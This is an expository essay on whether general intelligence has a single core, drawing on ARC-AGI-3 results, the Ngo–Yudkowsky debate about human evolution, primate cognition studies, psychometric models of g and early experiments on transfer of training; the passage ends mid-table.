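Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard harness with 81.2%. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the gap between the columns to the software around the model. But the adapter seems the fairer condition for a comparison with people, because human players remember what they were thinking a minute ago and the adapter gives the model no information about the game. ARC Prize reported that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Constantin notes that the organisation revised five of its metrics after launch, so that figure may not be exact.

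Systems that anyone can download have improved too. The winning score on ARC-AGI-2 rose to 91.25% in 2026. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes an entry that scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3, using an open model on a single graphics card. The entry had no training on the test games, but it tried short bursts of actions and kept files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts. This is learning in the ordinary sense, though it took place entirely in the model's context and the files.

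So Sutskever's claim is no longer true of short, self-contained games. Given a memory, the best models now learn an unfamiliar game from about as little play as a person does. It is less certain how broadly this result applies. The score counts only actions within a game, whereas Chollet's formula divides by all relevant experience. The test games were new to the models, but developers can generate thousands of similar ones for training, and if they did, the models are again like the student with 10,000 hours. GPT-6 Astra's best run was also expensive, costing almost $19,000. And a system can do fairly well on the older puzzles without being good at anything else. Faisal mentions a model trained from scratch with 76 million parameters, tiny by current standards, that scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2.

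Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the system impressive but said the key question is how robustly it can build such models of a game. He expected it to have plenty of trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world and to perform best where software can check the answers. The ARC-AGI-3 games have clear rules and a definite way to win, and a player can finish one in a sitting. A new employee, by contrast, learns for months from vague and sometimes contradictory feedback, and keeps what they learn. Sutskever had this kind of learning most in mind, and ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test it.

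## The argument from human evolution

Humans are the only known species whose members do well in one unfamiliar field after another, so the case for the core hypothesis relies heavily on how we came to be this way. People put the argument in different ways, but it usually has five steps:

1. Natural selection did not shape our ancestors for engineering, mathematics or physics.
2. Humans do all of these things.
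3. So the ability comes from a general capacity, and not from built-in skills for each field.
4. Little biological change separates us from the ancestor we share with chimpanzees, so the capacity is simple, or at least quick to reach.
5. Training an AI could find the capacity in the same way.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo debated the argument with Yudkowsky online in the autumn of 2021. Yudkowsky recalled pointing out, in an old dispute with the economist Robin Hanson, that people design cars without having a "Car Design Cortex". He also suggested that people prove theorems with the machinery their ancestors used to chip handaxes and deal with each other.

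Our ancestors did without physics, but it is less clear that they did without engineering. They made stone tools for more than two million years, and Ngo argues that once a group has technology worth learning, natural selection favours those who learn it. As for step 2, humanity does physics, but no one person could do much of it unaided. Someone who grew up alone on an island wouldn't invent calculus or build a rocket.

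### How much is due to culture?

The Harvard biological anthropologist Joseph Henrich attributes human cleverness mostly to knowledge that communities pool and hand down, and much less to the individual brain, according to Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* (2023). If he is right, an engineer differs from a chimpanzee mainly in having inherited thousands of years of other people's discoveries.

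Ngo used this to object directly to steps 3 and 4. In a write-up that he and Yudkowsky annotated together, he lists three differences between humans and chimpanzees. Humans have bigger brains, they have small adaptations that make them attend to and imitate other people, and they grow up surrounded by culture. Ngo thinks that chimpanzees have a fair amount of general intelligence but that nothing directs it toward skills such as engineering. Culture builds up only if each generation copies the last one accurately enough to lose less than it adds. Chimpanzees never copied each other that accurately, so natural selection did little to favour those who were good at learning from others.

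Ngo predicts that chimpanzees with our urge to imitate, raised in a human culture, could do a range of mostly manual jobs. There is little evidence for this. He calls the results from chimpanzees raised in human families, such as Washoe, moderately impressive but very uncertain. He also thinks it would be fairer to compare chimpanzees with children who grew up without human company, although abuse or disability may explain much of how those children turned out.

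Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, ran a more controlled comparison. They gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees in African sanctuaries, 32 orangutans in Indonesia and 105 German children aged two and a half, who had been talking for about a year but were years away from school. Ten tasks concerned the physical world, such as tracking a hidden reward or judging which of two quantities was larger. Six concerned the social world, such as following someone's gaze or copying a solution. If humans simply had more general intelligence, the children should have done better on both kinds of task.

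| Share of correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Using a stick to get a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Combining quantities | 64% | 69% | 61% |
| Working out from a noise where a reward is | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| **All social tasks** | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Gesturing to show where a reward is | 72% | 74% | 73% |

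The children were far ahead of the chimpanzees on the social tasks but only level with them on the physical ones. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that humans evolved special skills for learning from and communicating with others, and that these skills then give children access to the rest of their culture's knowledge. However, they acknowledge that the children also did better on three physical tasks that required them to work out a cause before touching anything. The human speciality might therefore be understanding hidden causes of all kinds, including other people's thoughts, which would be a much broader capacity and somewhat closer to a core of general intelligence.

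The participants' ages also matter. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, so the children had matched them on physical tasks in a quarter of the time. Herrmann and colleagues deliberately chose young children to limit the effects of schooling. But a general advantage in learning would show up mostly in how far someone eventually gets, and two-year-olds have only begun to learn. The equal scores are good evidence that toddlers don't yet have a general advantage in physical skill, but much weaker evidence about their ability to acquire such skill.

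The tests may also be too coarse. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (2012) found that monkeys performed similarly to apes on a version of the same tests, and *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* (2020) found the same for ravens. If monkeys and ravens score about as well as chimpanzees, equal scores may hide large differences in ability. *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals* reports that researchers have mostly not checked whether tests like these measure what they are supposed to measure, or give the same result when repeated.

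Even the children's social advantage may come partly from upbringing. Moore (2025), in *Information-seeking in humans and great apes*, discusses Kliesch's hypothesis that human babies take so long to learn to move that they have little to do but watch their caregivers, while young chimpanzees can go and explore. On this hypothesis, the resulting habits of attention persist.

A good reply to the cultural explanation is that culture is useless to an animal that can't absorb it. *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity* (Cantlon and Piantadosi, 2024) points out that other primates don't reach a child's level even with more direct social teaching than the child gets. In one experiment it describes, some chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys learned the first two stages of a puzzle box by watching, but only the children, aged three or four, learned the third. Learning from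 others may even demand more capacity than learning alone, because the learner has to keep up with someone else.

Archaeological evidence supports the view that biology gave humans their mental capacity and culture built on it. *Humans 40,000 y ago developed a system of conventional signs* analyses sequences of marks that hunter-gatherers made after arriving in central Europe. The sequences could encode about as much information as the earliest protocuneiform, a forerunner of writing that appeared more than 30,000 years later. If these hunter-gatherers already had much the same mental capacity as the people of Mesopotamia, accumulated culture must account for most of the change between the two periods.

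So culture explains much of what humans achieve, but it doesn't replace the general capacity in step 3. The same child can grow up to learn plumbing, contract law or physics, and a chimpanzee can't learn any of them. That capacity is a general ability to learn, largely from other people, and it produces little skill without a culture to learn from.

### Does AI have thresholds of its own?

Human abilities increased rapidly by evolutionary standards, partly because culture began developing quickly. Ngo argues that AI systems can't get a similarly large, sudden gain from culture, because they train on human culture from the beginning.

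In a later conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky replied that complicated systems often have thresholds in them, and that people imagine smooth progress mainly when they don't know the details. In human history, he said, the threshold was communication, or culture, or something like it. He argued from this that we should expect "some weird thresholds" in the development of AI too. He suggested that one might arise because developers can run more and more of an AI, whereas human brains can't join together or grow on demand. Ngo answered that it was hard to make a neural network use more computing power once it was running. That was a fair point in 2021, but developers have since dealt with much of the difficulty by training models to reason at length before they answer.

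Carl Shulman, another participant, had suggested a more specific mechanism in a comment on Ngo's write-up. Many kinds of work involve long chains of steps, and slightly reducing the error rate at each step can greatly increase the number of chains that succeed. Suppose a project has 100 steps and fails if any step goes wrong. With a 99% chance of success at each step, the project succeeds about 37% of the time. At 99.9%, it succeeds about 90% of the time. Shulman mentions that this might apply to programming, engineering and management. A system that improved steadily, with no abrupt internal change, could then seem to become competent in several fields suddenly.

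Ngo replied to Yudkowsky that people will fill in the gaps wherever AIs fall short, whereas humans had no such help. He argued that our ancestors' abilities would have risen more gradually if they had been able to learn from another species that already had a culture. Yudkowsky partly agreed. He expected companies to build industries that relied mostly on humans and used AI for one thing it could do, but he thought this would have little effect on economic output until AI could bypass the human economy altogether.

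This rejoinder is persuasive about AI's effects on the world but has much less bearing on the AI's own abilities. If a model can do nine parts of a job and a person does the tenth, the pair's output may grow smoothly even if the model's abilities jump. The person's help also ends once the model can do the tenth part. Yudkowsky's reply has a different weakness. We can reasonably expect some thresholds in any long and complicated process, but claim D needs one that raises ability in many unrelated domains together, and the human example doesn't give us reason to expect that kind in particular.

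### Brains with special parts

According to step 3, humans do not have built-in skills for each field, but adult brains contain specialised circuits. In *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?*, DragonGod uses the circuits for recognising faces to argue that the human brain is an ensemble.

But much of this specialisation seems to come from learning. People born blind, for example, use their visual cortex to read braille. Practice can also produce specialised circuits for chess, typing or the saxophone, which could not have evolved by natural selection.

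People may therefore get good at a task by developing circuits for it. This weakens step 3 if the "general capacity" is supposed to do engineering and physics directly, but it hardly weakens the claim that a general capacity learns to do them.

DragonGod also considers whether the brain's structure is an accident of history. Evolution works by small changes to what already exists, so if an early ancestor's brain was an ensemble, its descendants may have been stuck with one even if a more unified design would have been better. The brain's structure is therefore only modest evidence about which designs are possible for a machine.

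### A larger primate brain

Yudkowsky and Ngo draw different conclusions from the biological similarity in step 4. Yudkowsky takes it as a sign that something simple made a large difference. Ngo argues that our brains are too similar to those of chimpanzees, and that too little time has passed since the two lineages separated, for a major change in the underlying algorithms to be likely.

The anatomical evidence seems to favour Ngo's view. *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution* finds few qualitative differences between our brains and those of other primates. Even Broca's and Wernicke's areas, which people need for language, have counterparts in other primates. According to *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, the human brain has the mass we would expect for a primate brain with its number of neurons, and the expected ratio of neurons in the cortex to neurons elsewhere. The human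 brain is remarkable for its total number of neurons, which *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?* puts at about 86 billion, compared with 28 billion in chimpanzees and 33 billion in gorillas. The total can mislead when comparing more distant species. An elephant has 251 billion neurons, but only 5.6 billion are in its cortex, compared with roughly 18 billion in the human cortex.

Cantlon and Piantadosi think that humans differ from other primates mainly in how much information the brain can store and pass between its parts per unit of time. They argue against theories that a single special ability, such as grammar or understanding other minds, made us human, because each theory explains only its own domain and other animals have a limited version of nearly every proposed ability. Bonobos can learn some language, for example, and monkeys can learn to sort symbols into hierarchies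 with extra training. They also offer a biological mechanism, which is that the human brain spends longer producing cortical neurons before birth. This would need only a modest genetic change.

A difference in quantity can still produce a difference in kind. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of the pattern ABAB, which an animal can recognise only if it can hold four items in memory. But longer patterns need more memory and simpler ones need less, so each task has its own threshold. As its memory capacity grew, a species would cross these thresholds one after another, whereas claim D describes a single switch.

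Human brains may differ from those of other primates in more than size. *The prefrontal cortex* (2023), a review of the region behind the forehead that helps with planning and reasoning, finds that the region's basic functions are continuous between humans and other primates. However, working memory is much more developed in humans than in monkeys, and the frontmost part of the region has expanded enormously, apparently along with the ability to connect distant ideas. Cantlon and Piantadosi regard this expansion as part of a general trend in primate brains. Even if they are wrong, the evidence suggests that humans have more elaborate versions of parts found in other primates, rather than a new mechanism.

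If scale explains most of the difference, the "quick to reach" half of step 4 still holds, because natural selection could enlarge a brain faster than it could produce a new way of thinking. But then chimpanzees have the general capacity too, only less of it. For AI, this would favour the idea that bigger models become more generally capable by degrees, and would give little support to the search for a missing ingredient.

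### Is evolution anything like training?

Step 5 treats evolution as a training run. Natural selection rewarded our ancestors for surviving and reproducing, and general intelligence emerged as a by-product, so rewarding a model for correct proofs might have a similar result. But evolution works on genomes, and a genome contains hardly any of what an adult knows.

Byrnes's *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025) instead compares the genome to the code that developers write to set up and train a model, a person's learning from birth onwards to the training, and the adult to the trained model. Evolution is then most like an automated search for better settings in the code, a search that developers may or may not run. If Byrnes is right, human evolution shows that a search can find a very general learning algorithm, but it doesn't show that training a language model on mathematics will find another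 one inside the model. Step 5 becomes a prediction about what AI researchers might invent, which is how Byrnes expects a core to arrive.

Ngo had raised a related difference, which Yudkowsky accepted. Parents can pass on very little of their knowledge through their genes, so every child has to learn about the world again. Natural selection therefore strongly favored the ability to learn. A language model's weights retain what it learns in training, and it can do a lot with stored knowledge and techniques, so training may put much less pressure on it to become a good learner.

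This objection was stronger in 2021 than it is now. The best models can learn the rules of an unfamiliar puzzle game in context, without any change to their weights, so training has produced at least a limited ability to learn. But this is direct evidence about AI, and it doesn't depend on anything we know about chimpanzees.

Byrnes still thinks the human story is informative, if one looks at what people did after their brains had evolved. He imagines a demigod called Ev who designs humans 100,000 years ago, leaves them alone, and returns to find cities and video games. People got that far by repeatedly generating ideas, selecting the good ones, and building further ideas on those. A group of mathematicians can do this in a locked building with pens and paper, and come out knowing more mathematics.

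The AI researcher Quintin Pope argued in 2023, much as Ngo did, that the human jump came from passing on ideas far more efficiently than other animals, and that language models can already do this. Byrnes replies that Pope has explained how ideas spread but not how people tell good ideas from bad ones and keep building on the good ones. In early 2025 he thought that public AI models could not yet do this whole cycle to any significant degree, and he expected a transition once they could, though probably not within a single training run. This seems a better argument for large future changes than the comparison with evolution, because developers can look for the cycle in their own systems, while the comparison relies on a guess about what happened to our ancestors.

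### Which claims would the argument support?

If all five steps hold, the argument most directly supports claim B, that one capacity underlies competence in many domains. It also supports a version of claim A, since humans outperform chimpanzees in engineering, mathematics and physics. But that comparison is between two species, and it doesn't explain why one person, or one AI model, outperforms another. Cantlon and Piantadosi explicitly leave differences between people out of their theory, and any explanation of the correlations among human test scores needs separate evidence.

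Support for claim C depends on step 5. If natural selection counts as training, then selection for survival on the savannah raised a capacity that later turned out to be good for mathematics, which is transfer to a very distant domain. However, that selection covered a wide range of tasks, because our ancestors had to find food, avoid predators and get along with each other, all in the same lifetime. A developer who trains a model mostly on mathematics goes in the opposite direction, from a narrow range of tasks to a wide one, and human evolution contains no example of that.

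The argument from human evolution gives Claim D almost no support. A capacity can develop quickly on a scale of six million years and still increase only slightly in each generation. The human record would support a threshold only if it showed many unrelated abilities appearing at the same time, and neither larger brains nor accumulating culture could explain why.

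## Why people's test scores correlate

People who do better than average on a vocabulary test also tend to do better than average at rotating shapes in their heads, repeating digits backwards, and almost every other test psychologists have tried. So claim A, that performance in different domains correlates, is true of human test scores. Psychologists have disagreed for more than a century about claim B, that a single capacity causes the correlation.

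### Spearman's schoolboys

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman described how people's test scores correlate. At one preparatory school, he collected the boys' examination results and a ranking of their musical ability, and measured the smallest difference in pitch each boy could hear. He then calculated the correlation between every pair of measures.

A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. It is 1 if they do so in exact proportion, 0 if they have no tendency to do so, and negative if high scores on one test go with low scores on the other. If the correlation is 0.5, people who score above average on one test are, on average, half as far above average on the other, relative to how widely scores vary on each test.

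| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Classics** | | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| **French** | 0.83 | | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| **English** | 0.78 | 0.67 | | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| **Mathematics** | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| **Pitch** | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | | 0.40 |
| **Music** | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 | |

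All the correlations are positive, a pattern psychologists call a positive manifold. Boys who were good at Latin and Greek also tended to be better at telling pitches apart, although the pitch figures come from only 22 boys.

Spearman also noticed that the correlations fall along each row and down each column, with almost no exceptions. A single shared factor would produce this pattern. In the earlier formula, $s_{id} = \lambda_d g_i + k_{id}$, if all the scores and $g$ are on a common scale and the $k$ terms are unrelated, the correlation between tests $d$ and $e$ is $\lambda_d \lambda_e$. Any two columns of the table should therefore be in a constant ratio. Dividing the classics column by the French one gives 1.16 for English, 1.04 for mathematics, 1.02 for pitch and 1.11 for music, which is fairly close to constant for so few boys.

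Spearman concluded that dissimilar mental activities correlate only because they all depend on "some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". After trying to correct his figures for measurement error, he also decided that whatever the school subjects had in common was identical to what the sensory tests had in common. One of the corrected correlations behind this conclusion was 1.04, which shows how rough the method was, since a real correlation cannot exceed 1.

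### The general factor

Suppose that four tests all correlate with each other at 0.5. We can write the correlations as a matrix, with ones on the diagonal because each test correlates perfectly with itself:

$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 & 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 1 & 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 & 1 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 & 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Principal component analysis looks for the weighted sum of the four scores that varies most from person to person. The squares of the weights have to add up to 1, since otherwise we could increase the variation just by using bigger weights. The four tests are interchangeable here, so each gets a weight of ½. The variance of the sum (its average squared distance from the mean) is then a quarter of the total of all sixteen entries:

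$$\tfrac{1}{4}\,(4 \times 1 + 12 \times 0.5) = 2.5$$

This variance is the component's eigenvalue. The four tests each have a variance of 1, so the first component accounts for 2.5/4, or 62.5%, of the total. The other three components have eigenvalues of 0.5 each. If the tests were uncorrelated, every component would account for 25%.

The percentage depends partly on the number of tests. With $n$ tests that all correlate at $r$, it is $(1 + (n-1)r)/n$, so twenty tests with the same correlation of 0.5 would give 52.5%. It also depends on the method. Factor analysis, which psychologists often use instead, is designed to separate what the tests share from what is specific to each. In this example it gives a single general factor with a loading of about 0.71 on each test. The loading is the test's correlation with the factor, and its square is the share of the test's variance that the factor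 accounts for, here 50%.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that a general factor usually explains 40 to 60% of the variance in people's test scores. It also reports a correlation above 0.95 between general factors from different sets of tests, which different psychologists built to measure seemingly different abilities. The factor is therefore not an artifact of the choice of tests.

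That agreement is weaker evidence for a common cause than it may seem. If forty tests all correlate with one another at 0.5, for whatever reason, people's average scores on any twenty of them will correlate at 0.95 with their average scores on the other twenty, because averaging removes most of what is peculiar to each test.

The existence of a general factor adds no evidence beyond the positive correlations between tests. Kovacs and Conway (2016) point out in *Process Overlap Theory* that if all the tests in a set correlate positively, a factor on which every test has a positive loading is mathematically guaranteed. They argue that theories of intelligence have to explain these correlations, known as the positive manifold, and that the factor then follows automatically.

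The factor is usually called $g$, which can mean two things. Statistical $g$ is a summary of the correlations in a group of people. Causal $g$ is a real property of each person, such as the speed of their neurons, that makes their scores on different tests rise or fall together. Nobody disputes that statistical $g$ exists, but claim B is true only if causal $g$ exists too.

### Thomson's dice

Suppose you throw equal numbers of red and white dice and write down the total, then rethrow only the white dice and write down the new total of all the dice. If you repeat the whole process many times, the first and second totals will correlate at 0.5, because half the dice count towards both.

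Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, used dice to simulate the influences on test scores. He invented ten tests with 145 influences, of which 109 affected one test each and the other 36 affected between two and five. He and his students threw 145 dice for each of 36 imaginary boys, then applied Spearman's check for a general factor. The scores passed, even though no influence affected more than half the tests. Thomson said this did not disprove general ability, but showed that Spearman's calculations could not distinguish a general factor from overlapping smaller ones.

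Thomson had chosen which influences overlapped, but in a later version of the model, chance does this. Suppose that the mind contains 1,000 independent elements, which might be scraps of knowledge, habits or groups of neurons, and that each test draws on 500 of them at random. Any two tests will share about 250 elements. The correlation between their scores is the number of shared elements divided by the number that each test uses, which is 250/500, or 0.5. More generally, if two tests draw on proportions $p_1$ and $p_2$ of the pool, the expected correlation is

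$$r = \frac{p_1 p_2 N}{\sqrt{p_1 N \times p_2 N}} = \sqrt{p_1 p_2}$$

where $N$ is the number of elements. Four tests that each use half the pool therefore produce the matrix $R$, with the same eigenvalue of 2.5 and the same 62.5%. About one element in sixteen affects all four tests, but with twenty tests only about one in a million would affect them all.

Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn (2009) revived Thomson's model in *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence*. A follow-up, *Measuring mental capacity*, confirms that Thomson's model is statistically indistinguishable from Spearman's, though the two imply very different things about how the brain works.

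Tredoux (2025) argues in *A Gaggle of g's* that an element that can help with any test is already a small piece of general ability, so Thomson has only divided $g$ into small parts. The objection has some merit, because a person's total over all 1,000 elements would correlate with each test at 0.71, exactly the loading that factor analysis finds. But two people with the same total could have hardly any strengths in common, and there would be no single thing a person could improve to raise every score.

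A more damaging problem for Thomson's theory is that tests that seem to overlap more don't always correlate more strongly. For example, scores on repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards correlate only modestly, even though the two tasks look nearly the same.

### Abilities that help each other grow

In *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006) propose a theory called mutualism. They suggest that a child's abilities start out unrelated and become correlated by helping each other develop. A better short-term memory makes it easier to learn good strategies, for example, and good strategies make better use of memory. The paper compares these abilities to the parts of a lake. If lakes with cleaner water also had more fish and a greater variety of plants, an ecologist would probably start with how the parts of a lake affect each other,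 rather than look for a single "lake quality" behind all three.

Their equation for the growth of ability $i$ is

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = a_i x_i\left(1 - \frac{x_i}{K_i}\right) + a_i \sum_{j \neq i} \frac{M_{ij}\, x_j x_i}{K_i}$$

Here $x_i$ is the current level of the ability, $a_i$ is how fast it grows, and $K_i$ is the limit it would reach alone, which might depend on the size or speed of the relevant part of the brain. $M_{ij}$ is how much ability $j$ helps ability $i$. The first term makes the ability grow quickly and then level off as it approaches its limit. The second term adds growth for every other ability that helps. Growth stops when

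$$x_i = K_i + \sum_{j \neq i} M_{ij}\, x_j$$

so each ability ends up above its own limit by an amount that depends on all the others.

Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with sixteen abilities each. They drew each person's limits independently, so someone with a high limit for memory was no more likely to have a high limit for language. With every $M_{ij}$ at zero, meaning that no ability helped another, the final scores were uncorrelated. With every $M_{ij}$ at 0.05, the scores correlated at around 0.5 and a single general factor fitted them well. A third simulation represented the causal $g$ explanation, with correlated limits and abilities that didn't help each other. It gave almost the same results, so we can't tell from the final scores which process produced them.

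With these values in the equation, raising one ability's limit by 1 raises that ability by about 1.14 and each of the other fifteen by about 0.19. So one person may score well across the tests because of an exceptional memory, and another because of a gift for language.

Mutualism also explains why test scores in the first three years of life barely predict scores at eighteen. In the model, early scores depend on starting levels and speeds of growth, which don't affect the levels the abilities finally reach. There is also some evidence of mutual help in real people. Those with higher vocabulary scores later make larger gains in solving visual puzzles, and those who are better at the puzzles later make larger gains in vocabulary. However, van der Maas and colleagues chose the strengths of the links in their simulations rather than measuring them, so the simulations show only that mutual help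 could produce a positive manifold.

### Shared bottlenecks

Kovacs and Conway explain the correlation differently, with process overlap theory. They argue that a test question requires some processes specific to its subject, such as knowledge of words, and some executive processes, which are used to keep a goal in mind, ignore distractions and track what has changed. Questions about words and questions about shapes require different specific processes but many of the same executive ones, so the scores correlate.

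The theory gives the probability that person $p$ answers question $i$ correctly as

$$P = \prod_{l=1}^{D} \frac{e^{\,z_l}}{1 + e^{\,z_l}}, \qquad z_l = \sum_{m=1}^{C} \alpha_{il}\,(\theta_{plm} - \beta_{il})$$

The question draws on $D$ kinds of process, such as verbal, spatial and executive, and each kind contains $C$ separate processes. $\theta_{plm}$ is the person's strength in one of these processes, $\beta_{il}$ is how hard the question is for that kind of process, and $\alpha_{il}$ is how sharply it separates strong people from weak ones. Strengths add up within a kind, so a strong process can make up for a weak one. The probabilities for different kinds multiply, so strength in one kind can't make up for weakness in another. Someone with a 90% chance of coping with the verbal side of a question and a 50% chance of coping with the executive side will get it right 45% of the time, and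 perfect verbal ability would raise that only to 50%.

Kovacs and Conway cite an experiment by the neuroscientist John Duncan as an example of such a bottleneck. People watched two streams of letters and digits and read out the letters from one stream. A cue then told them whether to switch to the other. People with above-average scores on a reasoning test hardly ever ignored the cue, but those who had scored well below average almost always did, although they could repeat the instruction correctly afterwards.

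The bottleneck also explains why general factors tend to be stronger among people with lower scores. If someone often fails at the executive part of a question, their other strengths have little effect on their scores, so their results on different tests are similar. And it explains why statistical $g$ is nearly identical to skill at unfamiliar reasoning puzzles, which require little besides executive processes.

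On this theory, $g$ results from the correlations rather than causing them. Similarly, socioeconomic status combines income, education and occupation but doesn't produce any of them. Kovacs and Conway (2019) therefore treat an IQ score as an index of several specific abilities.

One can reject causal $g$ in this way without accepting the ensemble hypothesis. If a few executive processes take part in nearly everything people do, they resemble the core Yudkowsky describes, which is made of specialised parts that work together. Thomson's model is closer to an ensemble because it doesn't require any element that serves every domain.

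### Genes, brains and jobs

Supporters of causal $g$ have genetic evidence as well as the correlations. Van der Maas and colleagues report that, in twin studies, genetic differences account for 50% to 80% of the differences in people's scores on mental tests. Tests with higher loadings on $g$ also tend to be more heritable, as we would expect if genes acted mainly on a common cause.

In the mutualism model, statistical $g$ will be highly heritable even if separate genes set the limits of separate abilities, because a sum of many heritable things is itself heritable. This fits the failure to find any single gene with a large effect on intelligence. It is harder to explain in this way why tests with higher $g$ loadings tend to be more heritable. To reproduce that pattern, van der Maas and colleagues had to assume small genetic correlations between the limits, which reintroduces a weak common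 cause.

Brain measurements give mixed evidence on whether test scores correlate because of a single common cause. Tredoux puts the correlation between brain size and intelligence in adults at about 0.4, or 16% of the variance. Kovacs and Conway report that the condition of the white matter, the wiring between brain regions, accounts for about 10% of the variance in $g$. Both seem to influence many abilities at once, but they leave most of $g$ unexplained. Researchers have not found one place in the brain that corresponds to $g$, and factors from different sets of tests have different locations. However, reasoning puzzles consistently engage certain frontal and parietal regions. In one study of patients with brain damage, an injury that would lower IQ on such puzzles by one point elsewhere in the brain lowered it by 6.5 points in those regions.

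Brain damage can also ruin someone's spatial abilities and spare their verbal ones, or the reverse. Kovacs and Conway take this as strong evidence against a single ability that people use for both. It counts heavily against that version of causal $g$, but the psychologist Arthur Jensen, one of the best-known defenders of causal $g$, held a different version. He thought of $g$ as something like the speed at which the whole brain works, and an injury could destroy one ability without slowing the rest of the brain.

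Krakauer notes that general test scores also predict how well people do at school and at work, and even how healthy they are. This makes statistical $g$ very useful. However, most jobs and courses need many abilities, so a good index of those abilities would predict success whether or not they had a common cause. Socioeconomic status is also an index, and it predicts a lot about people's lives.

This evidence makes a single all-purpose ability look unlikely. A common influence on many abilities remains quite plausible, and it could operate alongside mutual reinforcement between abilities and shared executive processes. Kovacs and Conway's model allows for all three.

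### Differences between people and changes within one person

Statistical $g$ describes differences between people, so test scores from many people wouldn't show what happens when one person trains, even if we knew that causal $g$ existed. In Kovacs and Conway's example, the last survivor of a meteor strike would still have mental abilities but no statistical $g$, because there would be nobody to compare the survivor with.

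A capacity can be essential to a task without causing any differences in people's scores. Some reasoning puzzles can't be solved without telling coloured shapes apart, but colour vision hardly affects the ranking of people who all see colours normally. Similarly, if every healthy adult had the same amount of some general capacity, it would contribute nothing to the correlations between their scores. So the core that separates humans from chimpanzees, if there is one, could be largely invisible in human test results.

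Abilities that correlate across people can change separately over time. Average scores on some reasoning puzzles have risen by as much as 15 IQ points in a generation, while scores for vocabulary and mental arithmetic rose by only two or three points in half a century. People who are good at the puzzles still tend to have large vocabularies, but whatever improved the puzzle scores did little for vocabulary.

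The four explanations can all produce correlations of 0.5, but they have different implications for someone who practises a single test:

| Explanation | Effect of the practice on other scores |
|---|---|
| **Causal $g$** | None, unless practice raises $g$ itself, in which case every score rises |
| **Thomson's sampling model** | If practice improves all the elements that the test uses, another test that shares half of them gains half as much |
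| **Mutualism** | If practice raises the ability's limit, each other ability gains about a sixth as much in the simulation above; if the limit stays the same, even the practised ability falls back |
| **Process overlap theory** | Wide gains if practice improves an executive process that was holding other scores back; otherwise gains only on similar tests |

Spearman's data from one school illustrate why a correlation between two skills doesn't establish that training one improves the other. The 22 boys who took music lessons could typically hear a difference in pitch of 2.3 vibrations a second, while the 11 who didn't needed a difference of 5. Boys with a good ear may have been more likely to take lessons. But even if the lessons did sharpen their hearing, the correlation of 0.66 between pitch discrimination and classics doesn't show whether more music lessons would have improved the school's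 Latin. To find out, the headmaster would have had to give lessons to some boys and not to others, and then compare how much their Latin improved.

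## Whether training in one field helps people in another

Three years before Spearman's paper, the American psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth ran experiments of roughly the kind the headmaster would have needed. Many teachers then believed that hard subjects such as Latin strengthened the mind in general, as lifting weights strengthens an arm. In *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function* (1901), Thorndike and Woodworth tested people on a set of tasks, trained them on a similar task until they had clearly improved, and then retested them on the first set.

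In one experiment, five people practised marking every word in a book that contained both an *e* and an *s*. Before and after the practice, they also marked words with other pairs of letters, misspelled words, and every A on a sheet of 500 capitals. Some of the improvement carried over to these other tasks, but they improved much less than on the practised task. Accuracy improved most for words with *s* and *p* and words with *e* and *r*, which each share a letter with the practised pair.

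The gains could be very narrow. After about 250 minutes of practice at marking English verbs, one person cut the time for a set amount of work from 617 seconds to 431 and made half as many errors. When the same person marked other parts of speech, the time fell only from 42 minutes 36 seconds to 40 minutes 55 seconds, and errors rose from 15 to 50.

Thorndike and Woodworth also gave three of the tests twice to eight people who had no practice in between. These people took 5% to 14% less time on the second attempt, though they missed more words. So some of what looks like transfer may come from having seen the test before.

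Their explanation was that practice changes particular habits, and helps with another task only if that task uses the same habits. They called these shared habits "identical elements". Someone who has practised with *e* and *s* has learned to spot an *e*, which helps with *e* and *r*. The person may also have learned to scan the lines more efficiently, which helps with any pair of letters and could be why speed carried over better than accuracy.

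Thorndike and Woodworth's theory resembles the ensemble hypothesis but is also compatible with the core hypothesis. If every task draws on one general capacity, that capacity is an element all tasks share, and training it should help with all of them. The theory makes firm predictions only once someone has specified the elements, which Thorndike and Woodworth left to later, less rough experiments.

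### What makes transfer far

Psychologists have argued about far transfer ever since, partly because they mean different things by "far". In *When and where do we apply what we learn?* (2002), Susan Barnett and Stephen Ceci propose nine dimensions for classifying studies of transfer. Six describe how the situation changes between learning and use. Suppose that a pupil learns to calculate averages in a mathematics lesson:

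| What changes | Nearer | Farther |
|---|---|---|
| Field of knowledge | Another mathematics problem | A claim about a medicine |
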